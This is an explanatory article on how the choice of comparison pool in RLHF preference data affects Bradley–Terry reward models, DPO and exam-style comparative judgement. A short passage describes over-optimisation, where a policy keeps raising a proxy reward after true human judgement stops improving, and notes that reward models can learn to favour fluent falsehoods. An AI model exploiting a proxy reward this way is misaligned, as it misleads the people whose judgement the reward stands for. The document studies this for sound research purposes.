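# Comparison pools in preference data: who and what raters compare, and how the choice affects reward models and over-optimisation

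## How comparisons become a training signal, and where the choice of pool enters

Developers train language models partly on human comparisons, in which a rater reads a prompt and two responses to it and marks the better one. The two responses and the label make up a preference pair, and training on such pairs is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both responses come from a set called the comparison pool, which the developer chooses. The responses may be from any model and of any quality, or the developer may match them in quality.

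The choice of pool can affect several steps of training. It changes how hard the comparisons are to judge, which affects the labels. The reward model is trained on those labels and then guides the chatbot's training. No published experiment seems to have varied the pool with human raters and measured the effect on the final chatbot, so the evidence comes from studies of individual steps. The papers that established the method mostly describe how their teams handled the pool, without testing alternatives.

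### One prompt, followed through

In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert uses the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The developer samples two responses from a language model already trained on good example answers. The responses can differ because the model picks each word at random according to probabilities. In Lambert's example, one response explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, while the other mentions light and "the atmosphere and stuff". The rater prefers the first, which gives the developer one preference pair.

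Teams collect preference data in different ways. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method, in which both responses come from the same fine-tuned model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on the InstructGPT models, raters ranked four to nine responses at once. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so raters produce many labels from one reading. Other teams ask raters how strongly they prefer one response, on a five-, eight- or nine-point scale, though most reduce the answer to a win or loss before training.

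Next the developer fits a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which turns a prompt and a response into a single number. Training adjusts the model so that the preferred response gets the higher number. For one pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_preferred − r_rejected))) )

If the reward model scores the scattering answer 1 and the vague one 0, the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is about 1.31, and training makes a larger correction. Scores of 101 and 100 would give the same loss as 1 and 0, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores.

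During reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), from an earlier OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, gives one reason for the penalty: it keeps the policy from writing responses too unlike those the reward model was trained on, which are the ones the developer put in the pool.

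The reward model's score is a proxy reward that approximates the true reward, human judgement. Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the proxy after the true reward has stopped rising or begun to fall. Simulation studies have traced in detail how the two rewards change.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the reward-minus-penalty objective has a known best solution. In that solution the policy gives each response its original probability, multiplied by an exponential of its reward and rescaled. Turn this around and the reward becomes

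r = β · log(new probability / original probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

where β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Two responses to one prompt share the last term, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains can go straight into the loss above, with the policy's own probabilities in place of reward scores. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is larger where the policy currently has the pair in the wrong order. The pool therefore acts on a DPO-trained policy with no reward model in between.

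Developers can repeat the loop with responses from the newly trained policy, which are called on-policy data. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook, Lambert describes a working assumption among developers that on-policy data are the best to train on. He also notes that the need for such data "is not well documented".

### Why compare, when raters could give marks

Two raters who hold the same opinion may use a ten-point scale differently, one giving sevens where the other gives fives, but they can still put two responses in the same order. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people compared pairs of clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds on average to answer. The paper found comparisons easier for people to give than scores in some domains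 and just as useful for learning what people wanted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, still gives ease and reliability as the reasons for preferring comparisons to scores. Judging is also easier than writing, so someone who could not explain the colour of the sky may well recognise the better of two explanations.

The drawback is that a comparison doesn't measure how good either response is in absolute terms. As Lambert points out, the preferred answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. The label "A beat B" is the same whether B was excellent or hopeless. To turn many such labels into a score for each response, developers need an assumption about how scores produce labels.

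### The Bradley–Terry formula

Nearly all reward models trained on comparisons use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It was in use long before language models. Bradley's later review, *Paired Comparisons*, names food technology, marketing research and sport as the main areas for paired-comparison methods. The task is the same in every field. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) describes it as ranking items from comparisons with two possible outcomes, commonly by giving each item a rating on a single dimension.

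Give response A a hidden score a, and response B a hidden score b. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The formula subtracts one score from the other and converts the difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. If A is ahead by 1, raters choose it 73% of the time. A lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%, so the curve flattens as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The reward-model loss above is the negative logarithm of this probability, so fitting a reward model means finding the scores that make the observed labels most probable.

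Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. This is harmless in most settings, but it becomes a problem once a developer divides the pool into levels.

Few people who use the formula believe it literally. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because under the formula mistakes vanish as the quality gap widens, but people keep making them. Lambert is more critical in *Lecture 8*, arguing that preferences drift, depend on framing and can be circular, and that the formula combines helpfulness, tone, honesty and length into a single number. If raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences, and the best-fitting scores will depend on which of the three pairs the developer collected most often. The pool therefore affects which scores the developer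 gets where the formula is wrong, as well as how precisely the developer learns them, which would be its only effect if the formula were exactly right (how informative each comparison is depends on the quality gap).

### Three choices in one phrase

"Who do raters compare against?" can mean three different things, and a developer can settle each of them separately.

The choice of pool can mean the choice of which responses are compared. In a global pool, any response may be compared with any other, whatever its source or quality. In a stratified pool, the developer sorts responses into levels, by their quality or by the ability of the models that wrote them, and draws pairs within a level. Early practice followed neither design. Stiennon and colleagues sampled summaries from a growing collection of models, added ones written by Reddit users, and wrote that "We didn't have a systematic plan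 for which policies to sample from". They published label counts for every pairing, which add up to about 64,700 labels for their final reward model. About 44% compared a human-written summary with a model's, 41% compared two summaries from the same policy, and the remaining 15% compared summaries from different policies. Christiano and colleagues had earlier chosen pairs more deliberately, sending raters those on which several reward models disagreed most, but this made the results worse in some of their tasks.

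"Pool" can also mean the people who judge. A developer may treat all raters as one pool or split them by expertise, so that doctors see the medical prompts, for example. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, and used a second, unscreened group only to check whether the results held for other raters. When they divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time, the models predicted the left-out group's labels 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups in training. The choice of raters therefore made a small difference within a single team working from one set of instructions.

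The last meaning is the peer group, the people a rater competes with for rank or pay. Stiennon and colleagues paid by the hour regardless of output, gave every rater some questions from a shared set (10–20% of the total), and kept those who passed a fixed threshold for speed and for agreement with the researchers. They also dismissed the lowest performers, which meant comparing raters with each other. A bonus for the top tenth would make the peer group matter far more, because a novice ranked among specialists may see no point in trying. The risk is disengagement, a loss of effort or attention that shows up as guessing, repeated labels, haste or leaving the job.

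### Three models and 3,000 comparisons

As an example of choosing which responses to compare, suppose a strong, a middling and a weak model answer the same prompts, and the budget covers 3,000 comparisons. There are six possible pairings, three of which compare two responses from the same model. Typical responses from the three models have Bradley–Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0, respectively.

| Pairing | Chance that the first model's typical response wins | Global | Stratified | Stratified with links |
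|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong–strong | 50% | 500 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Middling–middling | 50% | 500 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Weak–weak | 50% | 500 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Strong–middling | 73% | 500 | 0 | 150 |
| Middling–weak | 73% | 500 | 0 | 150 |
| Strong–weak | 88% | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The global column splits comparisons evenly for simplicity. Drawing both responses at random from a single pool would give about 667 comparisons to each pair of different models and 333 to each model paired with itself.

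Comparing a model against itself doesn't help rank the three models, but it can help train a reward model, which has to rank responses. Two answers from the strong model are rarely equally good. The 50% describes typical responses, and in a particular pair one answer may be much better than the other. The weak model will also sometimes write a better answer than the strong one. Sorting responses by model is therefore only a rough way of sorting them by quality, and a developer who wants to sort by quality itself has to score the responses before the raters see them.

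In the purely stratified column, the labels cannot establish that the strong model is better than the weak one. Adding 10 to the score of every response from the weak model would leave the probability of all 3,000 labels unchanged, because weak responses were compared only within their own level. A reward model will still score every response, since it is a neural network that carries over patterns from one level to another, but nothing in the data checks whether it puts the levels in the right order. The last column uses 300 linking comparisons (an arbitrary number), which pair responses from adjacent levels and so put all the levels on one scale.

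### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement is how often two raters, or one rater on two occasions, give the same label to the same pair, while accuracy is how often the label is right, which presupposes a right answer. Reports on preference data tend to conflate the two. Stiennon and colleagues write of assessing "labeler accuracy", but they computed how often a labeller chose the same summary as a researcher. On one set of comparisons, labellers matched researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers matched each other 73% of the time (±4 points). The margins of error make these rates hard to distinguish, and the researchers' labels could not be treated as correct answers in any case. Researchers who had discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion may have corrected some oversights, and it may also have led some researchers to adopt a colleague's view.

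High agreement does not prove that raters are good, either. In the InstructGPT project, screened labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time and unscreened labellers 77.3%. The unscreened group may have had easier pairs or relied on the same surface cues, but these percentages are not enough to tell.

Agreement between raters also depends on the pool, even when the raters stay the same. If two raters independently follow the Bradley–Terry formula and A wins with probability p, they give the same label with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 79% for a quality gap of 2, 61% for a gap of 1, and 50% for no gap. If every response were exactly typical of its model, equally careful raters would agree on about 58% of the comparisons in the global allocation above and 50% of those in the stratified one, so the lower figure would not mean that the second group was less careful.

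Raters can agree on a preference even when the preferred answer is wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field up to reasoning models, warns that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer. In the blue-sky example, suppose the weak model produces two responses that both attribute the colour to reflection from the sea, one fluently and one clumsily. Every rater picks the fluent one. The label is fair as a comparison, but the reward model learns to score the fluent falsehood above the clumsy one, and no pair at that level shows it that a true answer would beat both.

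## Theory: what close and lopsided pairs can tell a reward model

A rater who compares two responses whose Bradley–Terry scores differ by 3 will pick the better one about 95% of the time. Because that label is predictable, it adds little. A label is more useful for estimating the difference between two scores when they are equal and the rater's choice can't be predicted. Fisher information measures this usefulness as how much one observation narrows down an unknown number. The theory covers the step from labels to reward scores, takes the raters' behaviour as given, and does not extend to over-optimisation.

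### The information in one label

Let d be response A's score minus response B's, and let p be the Bradley–Terry probability that A wins. A small rise in d raises p at the rate p(1 − p). If A wins, the logarithm of the label's probability is log p, and its slope with respect to d is 1 − p. If A loses, the logarithm is log(1 − p) and the slope is −p. Fisher information is the average of the squared slope:

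I = p · (1 − p)² + (1 − p) · p² = p(1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. With n independent labels on pairs that share the same gap, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(nI), which gives the last column below.

| Quality gap | Chance the better response wins | Information per label | Expected agreement of two raters | Labels for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
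| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.61 | 127 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.91 | 553 |

Agreement falls as information rises, because the probability that two raters agree is p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p) = 1 − 2I. A developer who keeps only the batches with high agreement therefore keeps the easiest pairs, whose labels do least to measure score differences. Low agreement is no better as a target. Raters who guess on every pair also agree half the time, and their labels carry no information, so neither agreement nor I measures data quality by itself.

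Fisher information describes only how precisely a label measures the size of a gap for someone who already knows roughly what the gap is. A developer who doesn't know which of two answers is better needs to find their order, and lopsided pairs are well suited to that. A tied pair has no order to find, while one label gives the right order 73% of the time at a gap of 1 and 95% of the time at a gap of 3.

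### What guessing does to close pairs

Close pairs are harder to judge, and a rater may give up on some of them. Suppose a rater guesses with probability g and otherwise follows the formula. Writing σ(d) for the Bradley–Terry probability, the chance that A wins becomes

p = g/2 + (1 − g) · σ(d)

The slope of p shrinks by the factor 1 − g, and the information becomes

I = [(1 − g) · σ(d) · (1 − σ(d))]² / (p(1 − p))

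On a tied pair this simplifies to (1 − g)²/4. An attentive label at a gap of 1 is worth 0.197, so the tied pair loses its advantage when raters guess on about 11% of tied pairs, where (1 − g)² = 0.786. An attentive label at a gap of 3 is worth only 0.045, and raters would have to guess on about 57% of tied pairs to bring them down to that level. It therefore takes much less guessing to erase the advantage of close pairs over moderately unequal pairs than over lopsided ones.

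Both thresholds assume that raters never guess on the unequal pairs. If raters guess at the same rate on all pairs, information falls most on the lopsided ones. At the 10% rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed, it falls by 19% on ties, by 23% at a gap of 1 and by 56% at a gap of 3. At a gap of 3, most of the information comes from rare upsets, and 10% guessing adds about as many accidental upsets as there are real ones. The argument for avoiding close pairs therefore depends on raters guessing more often when pairs are close, and only studies of real raters can show whether they do.

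*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models inattention as a gradual loss of attention instead of occasional guessing. The loss multiplies the score gap by a factor β between 0 and 1. Information about the gap shrinks with the square of β, so halving β leaves a quarter of the information. A tied pair gets a 50–50 label whatever β is, so when β is small, the label is as random as possible but carries almost no information about the gap. The paper also proves that when attention is unknown, only the product of β and the gap can be estimated from the labels. A gap of 2 judged with half attention produces the same label probabilities, and the same 61% agreement between raters, as a gap of 1 judged with full attention. A developer therefore needs other data, such as response times, to tell tired raters from similar responses.

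### Matching on earlier results

Some exam-marking systems use the p(1 − p) result by pairing scripts that seem close in quality. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, found that this makes each judgement more informative but can distort the scores. They simulated 100 items whose known scores had a standard deviation of 2. Each item had 20 comparisons, with opponents chosen either at random or by a Swiss tournament, which matches items with similar numbers of wins so far. With random opponents, all four statistical corrections they tried kept the errors small. With Swiss pairing, the estimates were too high for strong items and too low for weak ones, and the only correction that recovered the true spread was one that adds a small fraction of a win and a loss for every possible pair of items.

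The distortion arises because one item has to win when two strong items of nearly equal quality meet, and the winner then gets credit for beating a strong opponent. Enough rematches would even this out, but a typical exercise has few. Hamilton and Tawn's simulated schedule used earlier labels to choose later opponents, so their result applies to a developer who keeps re-sorting the pool as labels arrive, but not directly to one who sorts responses into levels beforehand with a separate scoring model.

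### Levels without links

Labels from a purely stratified pool cannot determine the order of its levels, as the example with three models showed. If the pool has K levels, adding a different constant to the scores in each level leaves the probability of every label unchanged, so more labels of the same kind cannot help. One of the K constants is harmless because the scale has no natural zero. Statisticians usually remove it by convention. For example, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores sum to zero. The other K − 1 constants set the distances between levels, and the data give no information about them.

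If no comparison crosses between two sets of items, there is no basis for ranking one set against the other. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) credits this point to Kendall in 1955. Modern treatments represent the items as points in a graph and the comparisons as lines between them. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) uses the graph's algebraic connectivity, a number that is zero when the graph is in separate pieces and grows as the pieces become better joined.

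*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) uses effective resistance, a quantity from electrical circuits, to assess whether items are linked by enough comparisons. It treats each group of comparisons as a wire whose resistance is one divided by the group's total information. The effective resistance between two items is then approximately the variance of their estimated score difference.

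In the earlier example with three models, 150 comparisons linked the strong model to the middling one and 150 linked the middling one to the weak one. Each of these comparisons spans a gap of 1 and provides 0.197 units of information. If each model had a single score, the estimated strong–middling difference would have a standard error of about 0.18. The strong–weak estimate adds two such differences, so its standard error would be about 0.26. The global allocation, with 500 comparisons for every pairing, would reduce that to about 0.10. But the true strong–weak gap is 2, so even 300 linking comparisons out of 3,000 leave little doubt about the order.

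Comparing the strong and weak models directly is sometimes more precise than comparing each with the middling model. Using all 300 comparisons on strong–weak pairs would measure the difference between those two with a standard error of 0.18, although it would not show where the middling model ranks. If the strong and weak models were 4 points apart, direct comparisons would be too lopsided, and comparing each with the middling model would give a smaller standard error (0.36 against 0.43).

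Reward models can also connect levels by computing scores from features of the text. A developer cannot estimate a separate score for each response, because each response typically appears in only one comparison (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*). *Ranking with Features* (2018) shows that when scores depend on known features, an algorithm may recover the scores even if no comparison joins the groups. This works only if the features have the same relation to quality in every group. If the longer of two weak answers is usually more complete but the longer of two strong answers is usually padded, a model that learned about length from weak answers would misjudge strong ones. A few comparisons between weak and strong answers could expose the mistake.

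### Every prompt is a level

Raters nearly always compare two answers to the same prompt, so the comparisons don't determine how scores for different prompts relate. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) prove this in *Poolwise*. If a number that depends only on the prompt is added to any reward model's scores, it cancels in every comparison, so the Bradley–Terry loss and the ranking of answers to each prompt stay the same. This is harmless if the developer wants the best of several answers to one prompt, but it can do harm when the developer scores a large dataset and keeps the top 30%, because the arbitrary numbers then affect which prompts' answers are kept.

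Sun and colleagues propose comparing answers to different prompts. They assume that the scores of answers to one prompt follow a normal distribution, and that a rater is more likely to order two answers correctly when their scores are further apart. In their model, raters order about 67.5% of pairs correctly when the spread of scores is 1, and 77.8% when it is 2. Doubling the raters' skill has the same effect as doubling the spread.

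Their proof that cross-prompt pairs do better has three steps. Take two prompts whose answers have score spreads s and t.

1. The gap between two answers to the same prompt has a spread of √2·s for one prompt and √2·t for the other. They assume that accuracy rises more and more slowly as the gap widens, so average accuracy over the two prompts is at most what a single spread of (s + t)/√2 would give.
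2. The gap between an answer to one prompt and an answer to the other has a spread of √(s² + t²), which is never smaller than (s + t)/√2.
3. If one prompt's answers are better on average than the other's, the gap shifts away from zero, which makes it larger still on average.

With both spreads equal to 1, the average gap between two responses' scores is 1.13 when they answer the same prompt and 2.10 when they answer two prompts whose average scores differ by 2. Labels rank pairs correctly more often when the gap is wider.

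Sun and colleagues state the theorem for any symmetric, single-peaked family of distributions, but their proof assumes that the difference between two draws has the same shape as one draw stretched by √2. Among distributions with finite variance, only the normal has this property. A larger assumption is that the difficulty of a comparison depends only on the score gap. For the same gap, a rater would have to find it as easy to compare an explanation of why the sky is blue with a cooking tip as to compare two explanations, and all answers to all prompts would have to be scored on one scale of quality.

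Sun and colleagues took their labels from an existing reward model, not from people, and added random errors. They trained reward models on 40,000 pairs, used each to pick the best of 500 responses, and measured the gain on the labelling model's scale. Cross-prompt pairs gave better results across six language models and two datasets. They helped most when the two answers to a prompt were of similar quality, simulated by taking the two middle-ranked answers of ten. They helped much less when the pair was the best and the worst of the ten. Pairs drawn at random had quality gaps about as small as those of the middle-ranked pairs.

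However, the paper's bound on the error in the learned score differences has p(1 − p) in the denominator, so it becomes very loose for lopsided pairs, and Sun and colleagues conclude that raters should compare responses that are fairly close. Wide gaps still help to get the order right, which is all a developer needs to pick the best of 500 responses. Close pairs help to measure the distances between scores. These distances matter in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the size of a reward determines how far the policy should move to get it.

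### Good rankings, worse selections

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested what happens when training ignores differences between prompts. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4, with four answers to each of 5,239 prompts. They trained the same small language models in three ways. The first version learned the rating differences between answers to the same prompt, along with the prompt's average rating. The second learned the same differences but with an average taken from another prompt, and the third had no target for the average. Each version scored the answers to 1,123 new prompts and kept the top 30% across all prompts.

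The version with no average target was the best at ranking answers to the same prompt. In the larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, it ordered 76.1% of pairs correctly, against 75.3% for the version trained on the correct averages. But the answers it kept were rated 0.118 points lower on average (interval 0.072 to 0.160). The difference was 0.095 points in the smaller model, and its sign was the same for all five random seeds at both sizes. In a related experiment with pairs from HelpSteer2, a second dataset, a model trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss selected answers rated 0.180 points lower than those selected by the version with correct averages.

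Reward models trained on pairs seem to learn something about prompts from the text, even though their loss does not require it. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed each prompt's typical score from six published reward models, three of them trained on pairs, all six selected worse answers on HelpSteer, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. But what the models learn about prompts is unreliable. In HelpSteer2, average human ratings hardly differ between prompts, yet differences between prompts account for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. Better selection has also not led to a better chatbot so far, as a preliminary test that fine-tuned models on the selected data found no difference.

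### DPO and the mix of pairs

In DPO, the proportions in which a developer samples pairs can reverse what the policy learns, even with unlimited and perfectly consistent data. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) traces this to a limit on the policy. DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can represent any set of probabilities over responses, but a real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can represent only some sets of rewards. If the true rewards are not among them, DPO settles on the closest ones the policy can represent, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

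Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, which only moves probability between A and B. For a small change, the rewards it can represent are α for A, −α for B and 0 for C, where α may be positive or negative, so it cannot put both A and B above C, as the true rewards do.

If nearly all the data compare A with C, the best fit makes A beat C by the right amount, so α is about 1. B, the best response, then gets a reward of −1 and ranks last. If nearly all the data compare A with B, α is about −0.5 and B ranks first. With equal numbers of all three pairs, α is about −0.43, which also puts B first. When the other two pairs are equally common, B ranks last once A–C pairs make up more than about 65% of the data.

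A stratified pool could produce this imbalance. If the developer put B in a top level and A and C together in a lower one, raters would compare only A with C among these three. Adding comparisons between the levels would not help until they made up about 35% of the total.

The example has one parameter, and the calculation holds only when the KL penalty is strong enough to keep the policy near its starting point. Gopalan and colleagues compared DPO with their corrected version on language models of up to eight billion parameters. The corrected version did better, but they did not vary the mix of pairs, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. They contrast DPO with RLHF with an accurate reward model, which would have improved the policy in this example, but a reward model too simple to represent the true scores would make the same kind of compromise between pairs.

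### When no single score fits

All of this assumes that the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters. If it does, fitting it to enough data recovers the true scores, according to the work reviewed in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026). But raters may have intransitive preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. With equal numbers of each pair, the formula gives all three the same score. If 800 of 1,000 comparisons are between A and B, and the rest are split equally between the other two pairs, the best-fitting scores are about 0.34 for A, 0 for C and −0.34 for B. C then scores above B, although raters prefer B to C. If the developer had collected mostly C–A pairs, C would have come first and A last.

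Uneven attention can cause a milder version of the problem even without circular preferences. Suppose A is 1 point better than B, and B is 1 point better than C. If raters give full attention to A–B and B–C but half attention to A–C, all three pairs will appear to have a gap of 1 point, and no set of scores can produce that.

Raters may also disagree with each other. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that each rater has a fixed opinion and that the randomness comes from differences between raters. Under that assumption, a 50–50 split can mean that two groups hold opposite views, and asking the same people again would produce the same labels.

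*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that when the formula combines such groups, it ranks responses by Borda count, the average chance of beating the alternatives. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, for an average of 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, for an average of 0.7. With equal numbers of each pair, the reward model therefore scores B above A, even though most raters prefer A. B may deserve the higher score, since it is nobody's last choice. But if the developer leaves C out of the pool, or puts it in a lower level where it is never compared with B, A gets the higher score.

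## Exam marking: experiments with matched and random pairing

In theory, matched pairs give more information per label than random ones, provided that judges stay attentive. Exam researchers have tried matching with human judges since the 2000s, using a method called comparative judgement. For each pair of scripts (candidates' answers), an examiner picks the better one. Software then fits the Bradley–Terry formula to all the decisions to give each script a score. These experiments test how the choice of pairs affects the scores, but nobody trained a model on the results.

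### Adaptive comparative judgement, round by round

Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes a system that his group at Goldsmiths, University of London, developed with the assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt. In its main trial, reported in 2009, 28 judges, most of them teachers, compared 357 portfolios of pupils' design work. The software chose the pairs, and the judges made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs.

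1. In the first round it paired portfolios at random, and each winner received a point.
2. In the next three rounds it used Swiss pairing, matching portfolios that had the same number of points.
3. After four rounds, when every portfolio had between 0 and 4 points, it estimated a score for each one with the Bradley–Terry formula (exam researchers use the closely related name Rasch).
4. From then on it paired portfolios whose estimated scores were about 0.67 apart, updated the scores after each round and repeated the process until it met its stopping conditions, which took 17 rounds.

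When two portfolios differ by 0.67, the better one should win two times out of three. Judges found such pairs manageable, and each gives about 90% as much Fisher information as an evenly matched pair.

### Scale separation reliability

Exam boards want to know how far they can trust the scores. The usual measure is scale separation reliability, which Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, describe as the proportion of "true" variance in the estimated scores:

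reliability = 1 − (average squared standard error of the scores) / (variance of the estimated scores)

In the portfolio trial, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.98 and an average standard error of about 0.67, so the reliability was 1 − 0.67²/2.98², or 0.95. Other early results were similarly high. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays judged by 23 teachers and examiners.

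The measure's weakness is that both of its terms come from the same comparisons. Anything that stretches the estimated scale raises the variance, and therefore the reliability, whether or not the scores have become more accurate.

### How chance wins stretch the scale

Bramley and Wheadon simulated adaptive pairing and obtained reliabilities above 0.8 even from random data, which contain no true differences and should give a value near zero.

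Suppose 16 scripts are of identical quality and judges decide by tossing coins. After four Swiss rounds, one script has four wins. Its later opponents had also won all their earlier comparisons, so the formula places it well above average. The software then pairs it with other lucky scripts. It wins about half of these comparisons, as the formula predicts for scripts with similar scores, so its score stays high. Comparisons with average scripts would reveal the error. If its estimated lead were 3, the formula would predict a 95% win rate, but it would win only about 50% of the time. But the software avoids such lopsided pairs. The standard errors stay small because every pair looks close and therefore informative.

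A direct check is to have two separate teams judge the same work and compare their rank orders. Kimbell reports a test on International Baccalaureate essays in which the reliability was 0.95 but the two orders had a correlation of only 0.64. Teams can also disagree because they value different things, so inflated reliability may not explain the whole gap. Two studies of mathematics scripts found closer agreement, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.87 against reliabilities of around 0.9.

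### The same 150 essays, paired two ways

Pollitt objected that Bramley's simulations did not resemble real exercises. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, answered with an experiment on 150 English essays from the GCSE, the exam that pupils in England take at 16. According to *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, the candidates had written a diary entry or blog of about 500 words on average. All the judges were GCSE English examiners. Hamilton and Tawn, who later reanalysed the data, give the design:

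| | Adaptive | All-play-all | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 150 | 20 of the same essays | 150 |
| Judges | 18 | 17 of the same judges | 16 others |
| Judgements per essay | 14.4 | 17 | 13.3 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 4.65 | | 1.77 |

The adaptive schedule began with random pairs and moved gradually towards the most informative ones. In the all-play-all part, Vitello and Bramley planned to compare each of the 20 essays with every other, so early results could not affect later pairings. This gave them an undistorted scale for those essays, against which they could measure the stretching.

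The adaptive arm had a reliability of 0.97, which fell to 0.82 after the correction, while the random arm had 0.70. In the final analysis, two years later, the adaptive arm's corrected reliability was 0.84 and the random arm's reliability was 0.72. The random arm's scores also correlated slightly more strongly with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for a different one. The adaptive arm's scores were therefore no more valid, despite their much higher uncorrected reliability.

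Most of the difference in reliability between the adaptive arm (0.97) and the random arm (0.72) comes from the spread of the scores, which had a variance of 21.6 in the adaptive arm and 3.1 in the random arm. The average squared standard errors, calculated back from the reliability formula, differed only modestly, at about 0.65 and 0.88. If the random arm had had the same spread as the adaptive arm, with its own errors unchanged, its reliability would have been 0.96.

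### Correcting the scores or the schedule

Hamilton and Tawn combined the data from all parts of the experiment, about 31 judgements per essay, and found a standard deviation of 1.24 to 1.52, depending on the statistical method. The adaptive data alone gave 4.60 with no correction, and still gave 3.76 with the default correction in a widely used software package.

The correction that did best in their simulations also did best here. It adds fractional wins and losses, which at the strength that suited these data amount to one imaginary comparison per essay, spread evenly over the other 149. Although each essay already had about 14 real comparisons, this addition cut the standard deviation of the matched arm's scores from 4.60 to 1.43. The imaginary comparisons link the top and bottom of the scale, and their large effect suggests that the real ones had linked them only loosely. The same setting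 shrank the random arm's scores too far, to a standard deviation of 1.15, so the right strength depends on the pairing schedule.

Hamilton and Tawn also propose simulating the exercise many times, treating the estimated scores as true and following the same pairing rules. They then subtract the average amount by which the simulated estimates overshoot from the original estimates. In their simulations this removed nearly all the distortion under Swiss pairing, but it requires the exact pairing rules, which were not available for the GCSE study.

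The company that ran the Goldsmiths software changed the schedule instead. Kimbell reports that in 2018 Rangel-Smith and Lynch simulated sessions with 100 items and found that reliability was inflated in about the first ten rounds, and more so with inconsistent judges. They recommended a gap of at least 1.5 between paired items and at least 15 rounds, or a gap of 2.5 and 12 rounds. Bramley told Kimbell that the first option would be enough to remove the bias, assuming a realistic spread of scores. No More Marking, the largest comparative-judgement platform, stopped working on adaptive pairing.

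### Does matching save judgements?

Defenders of adaptive pairing argue that random pairing wastes judges' time. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, there is little need to compare A with D. Pollitt and his colleagues pointed to computerised tests that choose each question to suit the candidate and reach the same accuracy with half as many questions or fewer. In Rangel-Smith and Lynch's simulations, adaptive pairing could reach a given true reliability ten rounds earlier than random pairing when judges discriminated sharply between items.

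The GCSE experiment gives this argument some support. Even after correction, reliability was 0.84 in the adaptive arm and 0.72 in the random arm. Reliability rises predictably with the number of judgements, and the random arm would have needed roughly twice as many to reach 0.84. But the two arms used different examiners, so pairing may not explain the whole difference.

Bramley asked Kimbell whether adaptivity is "worth it", given that random pairing is secure and only somewhat slower. The answer depends on how much the items differ. The table gives the average Fisher information per judgement, assuming that scores are normally distributed and the gaps between them are estimated accurately. Rangel-Smith and Lynch's two spreads represent inexperienced judges (1.9) and experts (6.6), because judges who discriminate better produce a wider scale.

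| Pairing | Spread of 1.9 | Spread of 6.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.125 | 0.042 |
| Gap of 0.67 (original software) | 0.224 | 0.224 |
| Gap of 1.5 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
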